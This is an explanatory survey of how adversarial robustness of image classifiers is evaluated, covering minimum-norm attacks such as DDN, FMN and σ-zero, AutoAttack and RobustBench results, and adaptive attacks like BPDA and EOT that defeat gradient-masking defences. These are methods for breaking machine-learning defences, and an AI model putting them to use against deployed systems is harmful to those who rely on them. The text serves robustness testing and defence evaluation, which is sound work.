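DDN, FMN and σ-zero search for the smallest change that makes the model wrong. Carlini and Wagner's attack uses a constant c to balance the loss against the size of the change, and it repeats the whole optimisation with different values of c to find a suitable one. Rony and colleagues ran it on handwritten digits and found that the best c varied between images from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a factor of about 65,000.

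Rony and colleagues' attack, Decoupled Direction and Norm (DDN), does not use the constant. It keeps the change to the input at ℓ2 length ε and adjusts ε at every step. If the current input is adversarial, DDN multiplies ε by 1 − γ, where γ is a small fixed number; otherwise it multiplies ε by 1 + γ. It then takes a step along the normalised gradient of cross-entropy and rescales the total change to length ε. At the end, it returns the smallest successful change it found.

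Near the decision boundary, ε alternates between increasing and decreasing. With γ = 0.05, one increase and one decrease multiply it by 1.05 × 0.95 = 0.9975, so ε shrinks by 0.25% every two steps. This makes the search finer than γ alone would allow. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, DDN took less than ten minutes and found smaller changes than Carlini and Wagner's attack, which took more than 35 hours.

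DDN works only for ℓ2. Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, extended the idea to ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ∞. Their attack, FMN, uses the margin instead of cross-entropy, and sets ε according to what the search has found so far:

- If it has not yet found an adversarial example, FMN estimates the distance to the decision boundary by treating the model as linear. It sets ε to the size of the current change plus the margin divided by the size of the margin's gradient.
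- If the current input is adversarial, FMN reduces ε by a factor of 1 − γ, or to the size of the best change so far if that is smaller.
- If it has found an adversarial example before but the current input is not one, FMN raises ε by a factor of 1 + γ.

The linear estimate divides the score by the size of the gradient, measured in the norm dual to the attacker's. The dual norm is ℓ1 for an ℓ∞ attack, ℓ∞ for an ℓ1 attack and ℓ2 for an ℓ2 attack. On the three-feature linear model with score 0.5 and weights (2, −3, 1), the ℓ∞ estimate is 0.5/(2 + 3 + 1) = 0.083, which is exactly the smallest successful change. On a deep network, the estimate is only a first guess, which later steps correct.

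After setting ε, FMN takes a gradient step and shrinks the perturbation only if it exceeds ε. DDN always rescales the perturbation to exactly ε, which Pintor and colleagues say hinders the search in norms other than L2, especially those that favour changing few input values. FMN also reduces γ and the step size along a cosine curve, slowly at the start and end and faster in the middle, to dampen oscillation across the boundary.

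The starting point can save steps too. FMN can begin from an input that the model already assigns to another class, such as a picture of something else. It first searches the line between this input and the original, halving the interval ten times to locate a boundary crossing to within about a thousandth of the line's length. The rest of the run refines that crossing. *HO-FMN* (2024) instead describes FMN as starting from the original input with an infinite ε, so the search can move freely until it finds its first adversarial example.

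Matyasko and Chau (2021), in *PDPGD*, kept the weighted sum of Carlini and Wagner's attack but removed the repeated runs. They treat the problem as a game between two players. One chooses the change δ and tries to minimise

‖δ‖ + λ · (penalty for a correct answer)

while the other chooses the weight λ and tries to maximise the same sum. As long as the model is right, a larger λ raises the sum, which makes changing the model's answer more important to the first player. PDPGD updates δ and λ together, so it can find a suitable weight during a single run. A count of right and wrong answers has no useful gradient, so the attack uses a smooth penalty instead, log(1 + exp m), where m is the margin.

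The ℓ0 norm is especially awkward for gradient methods, because making a change slightly smaller does not alter the count of changed features until the change reaches zero. Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, replace the count with a smooth approximation:

Σᵢ δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ), with σ = 0.001

Changing one feature by 0.3 adds 0.99 to this sum, changing it by 0.03 adds 0.47, and changing it by 0.003 adds 0.009. The attack can therefore reduce the sum gradually by shrinking small changes.

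σ-zero minimises this sum, divided by the number of features, plus a loss that depends on the margin. While the model is right, the margin contributes to the gradient and pushes the input towards a wrong answer. Once the model is wrong, the margin part drops out and only the pressure to change fewer features remains.

The approximation leaves many changes close to zero but not exactly zero, and each would still count in ℓ0. After every step, σ-zero therefore sets all changes below a threshold to zero. The threshold starts at 0.3, where feature values range from 0 to 1. It rises slightly when the input is adversarial and falls slightly when it is not, by amounts that shrink with the step size. Cinà and colleagues used the same settings for all 18 models they tested.

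Extra steps eventually stop helping these solvers. Scionis and colleagues combined smallest-change attacks, with a limit of 1,000 queries for each attack. They gave some attacks only 100 to 200 queries because further steps rarely improved the result.

### Leaving the allowed set for a time

FMN and DDN change ε because the smallest successful value is unknown. An attack can also change ε temporarily when the tester has set a fixed limit. In *Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation*, Pan, Wu and colleagues (2025) let the search exceed the limit and then bring it back. They argue that the search can escape local optima this way. A search stuck at the edge of the allowed set may find a useful direction outside it and return to a different part of the edge.

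Their constraint relaxation attack divides 150 steps into five intervals of 30. The step size halves at the start of each interval. For the first ten steps of an interval, the limit is ε plus the step size, and for the 21st step it is ε minus the step size, which pulls the search back inside. For the rest of the interval the limit is ε. With ε = 8/255, the values (in units of 1/255) are:

| Interval | Step size | Relaxed limit, steps 1–10 | Tightened limit, step 21 |
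|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 12 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 6 |
| 3 | 1 | 9 | 7 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 8.5 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 8.25 | 7.75 |

After every step, the attack clips a copy of the current input to the original ε and checks whether the model misclassifies the copy. Any adversarial example it reports is therefore within the tester's limit.

Pan and colleagues ran the attack on 105 models from RobustBench. It lowered robust accuracy more than AutoAttack did on 95 of them and used, on average, 38.3 times fewer forward passes and 15.9 times fewer backward passes. The difference was usually 0.1 or 0.2 percentage points, but it reached 0.71 points on one CIFAR-10 model.

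Relaxation itself explains little of the saving. Pan and colleagues repeated the attack without it on six models, the three most robust for each of two datasets:

| Model | AutoAttack | New attack without relaxation | New attack with relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, first | 73.71% | 73.71% | 73.59% |
| CIFAR-10, second | 72.08% | 72.12% | 71.85% |
| CIFAR-10, third | 71.59% | 71.61% | 71.42% |
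| CIFAR-100, first | 42.67% | 42.76% | 42.57% |
| CIFAR-100, second | 39.18% | 39.27% | 39.13% |
| CIFAR-100, third | 38.83% | 38.85% | 38.67% |

Without relaxation, the attack already came within 0.1 points of AutoAttack. Relaxation lowered robust accuracy by another 0.12 to 0.27 points, which put the attack slightly ahead. When Pan and colleagues added relaxation to the APGD part of AutoAttack, the gain was smaller, at 0.03 and 0.05 points on two models.

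The comparison of passes also overstates the new attack's advantage, because AutoAttack includes a random search that uses thousands of forward passes and adds little on these models. AutoAttack's targeted APGD run alone is a closer match. On one CIFAR-10 model, it reduced accuracy to 67.78% with 1,291 passes per image, while constraint relaxation reduced it to 67.55% with 166, still nearly eight times fewer.

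### Restarts

PGD usually starts from a random point within ε of the original input, so a second run may succeed where the first failed. If each run has a probability p of success on a given input, and the starting points are independent, the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each run independently succeeds with probability p = 0.05, the chance that at least one of k = 20 runs succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%. With 100 runs it is 99.4%. Restarts therefore seem to be a reliable way to make a weak attack strong.

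In practice, the gains flatten much sooner because p differs between inputs. Imagine 100 images that all have adversarial examples within ε. A single run has a 50% chance of success on 40 of them, a 5% chance on 20 and no chance on the other 40. The average chance is 21%. A tester who put this average into the formula would expect to break almost every image with 20 runs:

| Runs | Images broken, using the average p | Images actually broken, on average |
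|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 21 |
| 5 | 69 | 43 |
| 20 | 99 | 53 |
| 100 | 100 | 60 |

The attack succeeds on the easy images within a few runs, so later runs target only images that are difficult or impossible for it. The total number of images it succeeds on can never exceed 60, although all 100 have adversarial examples. A tester who sees the total level off might wrongly conclude that the remaining images are safe.

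Pan and colleagues took 18 images that constraint relaxation had broken and AutoAttack had missed, and ran AutoAttack on each with 100 random seeds. It failed every time on ten of them and succeeded in 5% to 47% of runs on the other eight. The average success rate over all 18 images was 12.56%. If every image had that rate, the formula would predict about 17 broken images after 20 runs, but 100 runs broke only eight. Zero successes in 100 runs do not prove that p is zero, but they make a value above 3% unlikely. Pan and colleagues chose these images because AutoAttack had missed them, so the figures do not describe images in general.

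A probability of zero usually has a cause that a new starting point does not remove. If rounding destroys the gradient throughout the allowed set, no run has a gradient to follow. If the loss favours inputs that the model still classifies correctly, runs from many starting points can end at such inputs. Pintor and colleagues observe that most published attacks are small variations on one technique, so they tend to fail together. Mądry and colleagues' 100,000 runs ended at very similar loss values, which also suggests that restarts alone may add little once PGD is working well.

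Restarts can take fewer passes if the tester drops inputs on which the attack seems unlikely to succeed. Pan and colleagues used five restarts, but from the second onwards they attacked only inputs that had come close to a wrong answer on the previous attempt. However, this attack will miss any input on which one run ends far from success but a later one would have succeeded.

### Aiming at chosen classes

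Changing the target class changes the loss that the attack optimizes, so it can succeed where repeated runs with the same loss fail. An untargeted attack on the margin always moves toward the incorrect class with the highest score, even when another class would be easier to reach.

Another input has one feature x, which starts at 0 and may move between −1 and 1. The correct class always has a logit of 5. Class A has a logit of 4 − 0.8x, and class B has 2 + 4x. At the start, A has the higher logit of the two wrong classes, so the attack lowers x to raise A's logit. At the limit of x = −1, that logit is only 4.8, and the attack fails. An attack using cross-entropy would also lower x. An attack aimed at B would raise x instead, and would succeed as soon as x passed 0.75.

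A random restart could also find this adversarial example. There is a 29% chance that x starts above 0.42, where B is already ahead of A and the untargeted attack follows B. Targeting B, however, works from any starting point in this example. In an image with thousands of features, a random start rarely changes the order of the classes.

Croce and Hein compared the two approaches using APGD with DLR. The untargeted version had five random restarts, and the targeted version ran once against each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the targeted version reduced robust accuracy further on 35 of 36 models. The largest difference was on a CIFAR-10 model, whose robust accuracy was 48.41% after the untargeted attack and 35.93% after the targeted one. The targeted version had the advantage of nearly twice as many runs, but four more random restarts would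 be unlikely to close a gap of 12 points. On handwritten digits, however, the untargeted version did better on six of nine models.

In an untargeted test, the target class only guides the search. Scionis and colleagues point out that an attack aimed at one class still succeeds if the model gives any other wrong answer during the search.

With ten classes, a tester can target every wrong class. ImageNet has 999 wrong classes for each image, and a full run against each would take far too long, so the tester has to choose. AutoAttack picks the nine wrong classes with the highest scores on the original image. Constraint relaxation first runs PGD, then picks the wrong classes with the highest probability at the point PGD reached, so it can include classes whose probability rose during the attack.

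### Choosing targets with MALT

Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, choose targets by how quickly each class can catch up, as well as by how far behind it is. They compute a score for each wrong class j:

(z(y) − z(j)) / ‖∇z(y) − ∇z(j)‖

The numerator is the gap between the logits of the correct class and class j, and the denominator is the rate at which a small change to the input can close that gap. In the example, class A has a score of 1/0.8 = 1.25 and class B has a score of 3/4 = 0.75. MALT targets the classes with the lowest scores first, so it would choose B, even though its logit gap is larger. In this example, the scores are the exact distances to the two decision boundaries, and only B's boundary is within the limit of 1.

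Melamed and colleagues prove that on any linear classifier, the class with the lowest score takes the smallest ℓ2 change to reach. Their experiments use ℓ∞ limits, where the exact linear distance divides by the ℓ1 length of the gradient difference instead. The ranking is therefore an approximation in those experiments, even without the network's curvature.

For deep networks, the method assumes that the gradients do not change much between the original input and a nearby adversarial example. Melamed and colleagues prove a version of this for two-layer networks with smooth activations, trained on data that lies in a low-dimensional subspace. They also measured the change in two large networks and found that it was very small along random directions but larger along the directions an attack would follow. MALT needs only the weaker condition that the easiest classes at the start remain among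 the easiest during the attack.

The full attack works as follows:

1. It takes the 100 wrong classes with the highest logits and computes the score of each, at a cost of 100 backward passes.
2. It selects the nine classes with the lowest scores.
3. It runs targeted APGD on each of them in turn, with 100 iterations per class, and stops at the first success.

In the worst case this takes 1,900 passes, compared with 9,727 for AutoAttack. In tests, MALT was about five times faster than AutoAttack on ImageNet and 3.5 times faster on CIFAR-100. The advantage is smaller on CIFAR-100 because AutoAttack's early stages succeed on more images, which then never reach its slow stages.

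Melamed and colleagues tested MALT on nine models from RobustBench. It fooled the models on every image that AutoAttack did, plus 22 more across the nine test sets. Robust accuracy was 0.01 to 0.07 percentage points lower under MALT than under AutoAttack on eight models, and the same on the ninth. On two ImageNet photographs, MALT succeeded by targeting the classes with the 18th- and 52nd-highest logits, which AutoAttack never tries.

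Most of MALT's time saving comes from leaving out the other attacks in AutoAttack. Nine runs of targeted APGD at the highest-scoring classes would take 1,800 passes. MALT's ranking adds 100 passes and, on these models, makes the other attacks unnecessary. On one ImageNet model, ranking all the classes instead of 100 left robust accuracy unchanged at 59.84%. Replacing APGD with FAB, the smallest-change attack in AutoAttack, raised it to 60.64%, so well-chosen targets still need a strong attack.

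## Running several attacks together

A single well-designed attack can match AutoAttack on many models, but testers do not know which attack will work on a new model. They therefore usually run several attacks and count an input as robust only if all of them fail.

### Why a combination beats its best member

Suppose a model classifies ten inputs correctly, and a tester runs three attacks on each of them.

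| Attack | Inputs it breaks | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 50% |
| B | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 | 50% |
| C | 1, 7, 8 | 70% |
| All three | 1 to 8 | 20% |

Only inputs 9 and 10 survive all three attacks, so the combined robust accuracy is 20%, although no single attack lowers accuracy below 50%. The average of the three results, 57%, would mislead because an attacker needs only one success per input. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced the public ranking, notes that an earlier benchmark, DEEPSEC, made this mistake.

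Attack C is the weakest of the three, but it adds the most to A. A and B together leave four inputs unbroken, while A and C leave three. A strong attack adds little if it breaks the same inputs as the attacks the tester already has.

The tester also doesn't need to run every attack on every input. If A runs first, B needs to run only on the five inputs that A didn't break, and C only on the four that remain after B. This takes 19 runs instead of 30. The order changes the total running time but not the final 20%. If C takes 50 times as long per input as the others, running it last takes 10 + 5 + 4 × 50 = 215 units of time. Running it first, followed by A and then B, takes 10 × 50 + 7 + 3 = 510.

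### The four attacks in AutoAttack

AutoAttack runs four attacks in this order, each only on the inputs that survived the earlier ones:

1. **APGD with cross-entropy.** This is the version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. It makes one untargeted run of 100 iterations.
2. **APGD with targeted DLR.** It makes one run of 100 iterations against each of nine wrong classes.
3. **FAB.** This attack looks for the smallest successful change, again with 100 iterations against each of nine classes. At each iteration it treats the boundary between the correct class and the target class as flat.
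4. **Square Attack.** This is a random search that uses only the model's scores. It makes one run of 5,000 queries.

Croce and Hein had to modify DLR for the second attack. The original DLR divides by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits. If the target is the third-highest class, the numerator and denominator are the same size whenever the model classifies the input correctly. The loss is then always −1, which leaves the attack no gradient to follow. The targeted version replaces the third-highest logit in the denominator with the average of the third and fourth. With logits of 40, 0, −10 and −20 and the third class as the target, the loss is −50/55, or about −0.91, and can change as the target's logit rises.

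The table below gives robust accuracy for five of the models that Croce and Hein tested in 2020. The last column gives the figure each model's designers had published.

| Model | No attack | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. CIFAR-10, extra training data | 89.69% | 61.74% | 59.54% | 60.12% | 66.63% | 59.53% | 62.5% |
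| 2. CIFAR-10, k-winners-take-all | 79.28% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% | 52.4% |
| 3. CIFAR-10 | 92.82% | 69.62% | 29.73% | 29.10% | 66.77% | 26.93% | 66.9% |
| 4. CIFAR-10 | 93.52% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% | 31.4% |
| 5. Handwritten digits | 98.47% | 94.05% | 93.56% | 94.74% | 88.00% | 87.99% | 94.61% |

Model 2 keeps only the largest activations in each layer, which disrupts its gradients. Square Attack, which needs no gradient, broke more of its images than any other single attack, while FAB broke none. On model 4, APGD with cross-entropy failed on 89.48% of images, but APGD with targeted DLR broke every image.

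On 31 of the 46 models in Croce and Hein's main results, running all four AutoAttack attacks lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points more than the best single attack did. The difference exceeded one point on only five models, and the largest was 2.17 points, on model 3. AutoAttack therefore mainly protects against choosing the wrong attack. Targeted APGD was the safest single choice, as it was never more than 12 points behind the best attack on the same model. The other attacks trailed the best one by up to 89 points for APGD with cross-entropy, about 70 for Square Attack and 59 for FAB.

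The full test covered 49 deterministic models, mostly from papers at recent conferences. AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the published figure on 48 of them. The reduction was more than 10 points on 13 models and more than 30 on eight. On the remaining model, AutoAttack's result was 0.03 points higher than the published one, which came from an attack that needed much more computation, with 180 restarts of 200 iterations each. Some published figures used only part of the test set, so small differences mean little, but sampling cannot explain a drop of 30 points.

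Croce and Hein also ran nine tests on defences that add randomness to the model. In three, they averaged 20 gradients at each APGD step. They also left out FAB in these tests because its adversarial examples lie so close to the decision boundary that a small random change can undo them. The other six tests covered three versions of one defence at two values of ε. Randomness had little influence on the first version, so Croce and Hein attacked it without averaging and reused the adversarial examples on the other two. Robust accuracy was below the published figure in all nine tests, and by more than 10 points in seven. Croce and Hein recommended AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences but did not claim it was the strongest possible attack.

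### RobustBench in 2026

The organisers of RobustBench run AutoAttack on each model themselves. To suit this test, Croce and colleagues require that a model have gradients that are not generally zero, give the same answer each time, and classify inputs without running an optimisation of its own. The ranking therefore provides little evidence of AutoAttack's reliability on other kinds of defence.

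Each RobustBench entry lists a model's robust accuracy under AutoAttack and the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found. RobustBench invites researchers to submit stronger attacks, so the second figure can fall after a model joins the ranking. In 2021, the two figures differed by 0.01 to 0.06 points for the top three CIFAR-10 models.

In April 2026, the top two entries in the CIFAR-100 ranking on RobustBench were:

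| Model | AutoAttack | Best known attack |
|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-70-16, trained with 50 million synthetic images | 42.67% | 42.66% |
| The same network with MeanSparse added | 44.78% | 42.25% |

MALT produced the 0.01-point reduction for the leading model. MeanSparse is an operator that suppresses small variations in a network's internal features. Under AutoAttack, adding it seemed to raise robust accuracy by 2.11 points. The lower figure comes from APGD combined with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), a technique that replaces a layer's unhelpful gradient with that of a smoother function. Under that attack, the modified network does slightly worse than the original, so AutoAttack alone would have ranked the two models in the wrong order.

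AutoAttack remains the standard test. *VanillaBench* (2026) calls RobustBench the most widely used standardised benchmark for adversarial robustness. It also notes that RobustBench lists only robust models, so readers cannot see how much ordinary accuracy these models lose compared with models trained without a defence.

### The limits of a fixed sequence

AutoAttack runs the same attacks with the same settings on every model, so its results are comparable, but it does not adapt to a defence's design. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke 13 published defences by designing an attack for each one. They found that no single strategy would have been enough for all 13, and concluded that such attacks cannot be automated.

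Scionis and colleagues point out that a fixed sequence also doesn't show how many adversarial examples it has missed. AutoAttack does not return the smallest successful change for each input, so they had to run it at up to ten values of ε per model and join the points to approximate a robustness curve.

### Evolving a chain of attacks

In *Composite Adversarial Attacks* (2020), Mao, Chen and colleagues searched automatically for a better sequence of attacks. AutoAttack begins each of its attacks at or near the original input, so it loses any progress a failed attack made. In a composite attack, each attack starts from the previous one's output. If the first attack moves an image close to the decision boundary without crossing it, the second can continue from there. After each attack, a projection keeps the total change from the original within ε. An adversarial example found at any point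 in the chain counts as a success.

For ℓ∞, Mao and colleagues used six attacks, including FGSM, PGD and a targeted form of PGD, plus an option that does nothing. Each attack had eight possible perturbation sizes and eight possible step counts. A chain of three therefore has (7 × 8 × 8)³ combinations, or about 90 million. They searched these with a genetic algorithm:

1. It generates 20 random chains and tests them on 4,000 CIFAR-10 training images.
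2. It scores each chain by the robust accuracy it leaves, with a penalty for the number of gradients it computes.
3. It produces ten new chains by combining and randomly altering existing ones, then keeps the best.
4. It repeats this for 40 generations.

The search tested about 420 chains and took three days on one graphics processor. The best chain reduced robust accuracy to 49.18% on the model used for the search. The best randomly chosen chain reduced it to 52.09%, but the random search tried only 100 chains and took eight hours.

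The winning chain starts with targeted PGD, using 50 steps for each of nine classes, and then repeats it with 25 steps per class. It ends with 125 steps of untargeted PGD on the margin loss. This takes 9 × 50 + 9 × 25 + 125 = 800 gradient evaluations, while Mao and colleagues count 4,850 for AutoAttack. They then used the same chain on other models without repeating the search. On seven CIFAR-10 models, including the one used for the search, it lowered robust accuracy by 0.07 to 0.68 points more than AutoAttack. On two ImageNet models attacked in ℓ∞, the differences were 1.73 and 2.13 points. Searching separately for each CIFAR-10 model lowered robust accuracy by only about 0.1 points more on average, so most testers would have little reason to run a new search.

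It is less clear how much the chaining itself contributes. Mao and colleagues also searched for the best set of attacks to run separately. The set they found also used 800 gradient evaluations, but it left robust accuracy 0.20 to 0.86 points higher than the chain did on the seven CIFAR-10 models. However, the set ran targeted PGD once where the chain ran it twice, and it included PGD with cross-entropy, so the two methods differed in more than their starting points.

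Chaining had a far larger effect when Mao and colleagues removed the ε limit. They tested two defences on photographs of birds and bicycles with 19 attacks, such as adding fog, rotating the image or changing pixels with gradients estimated from the model's scores. Each defence had a robust accuracy of nearly 100% against the attacks run separately, but a chain that added fog twice and then changed pixels reduced it to around zero. Without a limit, a chain can alter an image more than any of its attacks can alone, which probably explains much of the difference.

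### Searching for an attack on a particular model

Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, tried to automate part of what Tramèr and colleagues had done by hand. Their tool, Adaptive AutoAttack, searches for a new sequence for every model. It chooses from three kinds of component:

- **Attacks.** There are eight, from FGSM to APGD and Square Attack, each with adjustable settings such as the number of steps and restarts.
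- **Losses.** There are five formulas, including cross-entropy, the margin loss and DLR. Most can use logits or probabilities, and the attack can be targeted or untargeted.
- **Changes to the model.** The tool can remove a layer if its input and output have the same dimensions, or use BPDA to replace the layer's gradient.

The changed model only helps the attack find candidates. A candidate counts as an adversarial example only if the original model also misclassifies it.

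The search takes four steps:

1. It tries the possible changes to the model, using APGD with cross-entropy, and keeps the version that gives the strongest attack.
2. It tests 64 attack configurations on 100 images. A statistical model uses the results so far to suggest which configuration to try next.
3. It tests the best 16 configurations on 200 images and the best four of those on 400, then adds the winner to the sequence.
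4. It removes every image that the winner breaks and repeats steps 2 and 3 on the rest, until the sequence contains three attacks.

Choosing one attack this way takes 6,400 + 3,200 + 1,600 = 11,200 runs on single images. Testing all 64 configurations on a test set of 10,000 images would take 640,000 runs. Halving the number of images in the search raised average robust accuracy on eight models from 9.96% to 10.12%.

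Yao and colleagues report that their tool found between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack on 10 of 24 defences, where the percentages are points of robust accuracy. These five models illustrate where the gains occurred and what they cost:

| Defence (CIFAR-10) | AutoAttack | Adaptive AutoAttack | AutoAttack's time | Search time | Time to run the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
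| Adversarial training, a top RobustBench model at the time | 62.80% | 62.79% | 818 min | 761 min | 226 min |
| Adversarial training plus random rotation | 49.53% | 41.99% | 255 min | 900 min | 462 min |
| JPEG compression plus a layer that distorts gradients | 15.27% | 5.24% | 261 min | 746 min | 79 min |
| Detector that rejects suspicious inputs, first model | 77.64% | 39.54% | 101 min | 296 min | 108 min |
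| Detector that rejects suspicious inputs, second model | 6.25% | 3.07% | 110 min | 502 min | 56 min |

The search gained almost nothing on the five adversarially trained models that Yao and colleagues took from RobustBench, with results between 0.08 points lower and 0.02 points higher than AutoAttack's. It did much better on defences that hide gradients, add randomness or reject inputs, which AutoAttack's fixed settings suit poorly. On the model with JPEG compression, most of the gain came from removing the layer that distorted the gradients.

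On the second detector, a weak attack worked best. The search chose PGD with a loss that only lowers the correct class's probability. The detector catches stronger attacks because they make the model very confident in the wrong answer, which this attack does not do. A tester who had kept only the strongest attacks would have missed it. Yao and colleagues deliberately included older and weaker methods in their search to cover such cases.

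The two largest gains required more computation than the standard settings allow. On the first detector, a sequence of eight attacks lowered robust accuracy to 26.87%, a gain of 50.8 points. The usual three attacks gained 38.1 points. On an adversarially trained k-winners-take-all network, the standard search gained 1.35 points. Yao and colleagues increased this to 47.2 points by raising the time limit from 1 to 30 seconds per image, but the search then took about 26 hours and the attack another 38. With standard settings throughout, the tool gained at least three points on nine defences.

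Yao and colleagues also say that their attacks were typically twice as fast as AutoAttack on the other 14 models, but this excludes search time. With the search included, their tool took 1.2 to 22 times as long as AutoAttack on each of the 24 models. The extra time brings almost no benefit for an adversarially trained model, but it may still cost less than an expert's time when the defence is unusual.

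The search can use only the components it has. Tramèr and colleagues had broken the second detector completely with an attack that moves between the original image and an adversarial one. The search lacked that technique and left the detector with a robust accuracy of 3.07%. In another test, Yao and colleagues removed the one attack already known to break a particular defence. That attack had reduced the defence's robust accuracy to 0.16%. The search found a substitute that reduced it to 2.31%, compared with 5.40% for AutoAttack. In 2021, Yao and colleagues thought that inventing truly new attacks could not be fully automated. AI agents that can write attack code have since begun to test that view.

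## Attacks fitted to a particular defence

AutoAttack can miss many adversarial examples on defences with gradient masking, which makes a model's gradients useless to an attack without removing the adversarial examples. A tester has to find the part of the defence that makes the gradients useless and design an attack to get past it.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) identified three common causes of gradient masking: steps with no useful derivative, randomness, and very long computations. They argued that researchers should test every new defence with an adaptive attack, designed with full knowledge of the finished defence and within the limits of the threat model.

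### Steps with no derivative

Many defences process an image before passing it to the classifier, for example by compressing it as a JPEG or reducing the number of colour levels. These steps round values, so a tiny change to the input usually doesn't change the output, and the derivative is zero.

Suppose a defence rounds a single feature x to the nearest tenth, and the margin is 0.35 minus the rounded value. At x = 0.30 the margin is 0.05, so the model classifies the input correctly. An attacker who may change x by 0.08 can raise it to 0.38, which rounds to 0.4. The margin is then −0.05, and the model misclassifies the input. PGD doesn't find this adversarial example because rounding makes the gradient at 0.30 zero.

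BPDA fills in the missing derivative. If g is the processing step and f the classifier, the simplest version is:

∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇ᵤ f(u), evaluated at u = g(x)

The attack runs the real g on the forward pass, but on the backward pass it treats g as the identity function, which returns its input unchanged. In the example, the margin's derivative becomes −1, so the attack raises x and succeeds.

If g is not close to the identity, the tester can approximate it with another smooth function. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so with ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Athalye and colleagues replaced each sudden jump from 0 to 1 with a gradual slope. They also found that BPDA works much better if the tester keeps the real g on the forward pass. The approximate gradient is slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more steps.

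### Randomness

Other defences change the input or the network at random each time they run, so a gradient from one run may be a poor guide to the next. Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages the gradient over many runs:

∇ₓ E[f(t(x))] = E[∇ₓ f(t(x))] ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ ∇ₓ f(tᵢ(x))

Here t is the random transformation, E is the average over all its possible values, and t₁ to tₙ are n random samples of it.

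The number of samples matters because PGD uses the sign of the gradient. Suppose the true gradient for one pixel is 0.1, and the randomness adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. A single sample has the correct sign only 54% of the time. Averaging 100 samples cuts the standard deviation to 0.1 and raises this to 84%, but each step then takes 100 times as much computation.

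One defence resized and padded each image at random. Its designers thought it computationally impossible for an attack to account for many of these random choices at once. Athalye and colleagues ran such an attack using expectation over transformation (EOT) and reduced the model's accuracy from 32.8% to zero.

### Very long computations

Some defences run a network dozens or hundreds of times on each input. The gradient through so many stages can vanish or explode, and computing it with standard backpropagation takes too much memory, because backpropagation stores the intermediate results of every stage.

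One remedy is to change the variable that the attack searches over. If the defence uses a function g that repeatedly adjusts an image until it fits a certain pattern, the tester looks for a differentiable function h whose outputs already fit that pattern, so that g(h(z)) = h(z). The attack can then search over z without computing the gradient of g.

If memory is the only obstacle, the tester can compute the exact gradient in stages, a method called gradient checkpointing. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, use it as follows:

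1. The attack runs the whole defence forward and saves only the image and the random noise at each stage.
2. It returns to the last stage, recomputes it from the saved image and noise, and finds that stage's derivative.
3. It multiplies this derivative into the gradient so far, discards the intermediate results and moves to the stage before.

The defences count their stages down from T to 0, so the gradient at stage t is:

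∂L/∂xₜ = ∂L/∂xₜ₋₁ · ∂D(xₜ, zₜ)/∂xₜ

D is one stage of the defence and zₜ is its noise. In Du and colleagues' tests, checkpointing kept GPU memory use constant and doubled the running time. Ordinary backpropagation ran out of memory after 150 of the defence's 1,500 stages. But checkpointing computes the same gradient as ordinary backpropagation, so it doesn't fix a gradient that really vanishes.

### Defences broken in 2018 and 2020

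Athalye and colleagues tested nine defences from one 2018 machine-learning conference, all of which claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on gradient masking. The new attacks broke six of these completely and one partly. Four of the results were:

| Defence | Cause of masking | Remedy | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | No derivative | BPDA | 50% | 0% |
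| Rebuilding images from patches and similar changes | No derivative, randomness | BPDA and EOT | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Randomness | EOT | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which moves images towards likelier ones | Long computation | BPDA | 46% | 9% |

One defence, Defense-GAN, partly survived. It rebuilds handwritten digits with a generative network, and BPDA succeeded on 45% of the digits. The two defences without gradient masking used adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues could not lower the published figures for either.

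Adding a defence to adversarial training can make a model weaker. A network with both thermometer encoding and adversarial training was claimed to be 80% accurate under attack, but BPDA reduced its accuracy to 30%. Adversarial training alone gave about 50%. The designers had trained the combined network on a weak attack, so it did not learn to resist a stronger one.

Adaptive attacks soon became common in papers on new defences. Tramèr and colleagues estimate that almost no defence papers used them in 2017, a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. Almost all of the 13 defences they broke had already faced an adaptive attack, but many designers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence, without adapting it to their own.

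### The case for simple attacks

Tramèr and colleagues argue that attacks on complex defences need not be complex. They started each attack with something close to plain gradient descent on a suitable loss, and added to it only when that failed. When a simple attack fails, the tester can more easily see why and what to change next. Complex defences also tend to depend on a few components, and an attack on those is often simpler and stronger.

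They distilled their work into six pieces of advice, and listed the defences that illustrate each one:

| Advice | Defences (of 13) |
|---|---|
| Attack the whole defence, including any processing of the input | 7 |
| Find the components that matter and target those | 6 |
| Choose an objective that makes the attack easier, such as a target class | 6 |
| Make sure that a higher loss means a stronger attack | 5 |
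| Try different optimisers and settings, including attacks without gradients | 5 |
| Use a strong adaptive attack for adversarial training | 3 |

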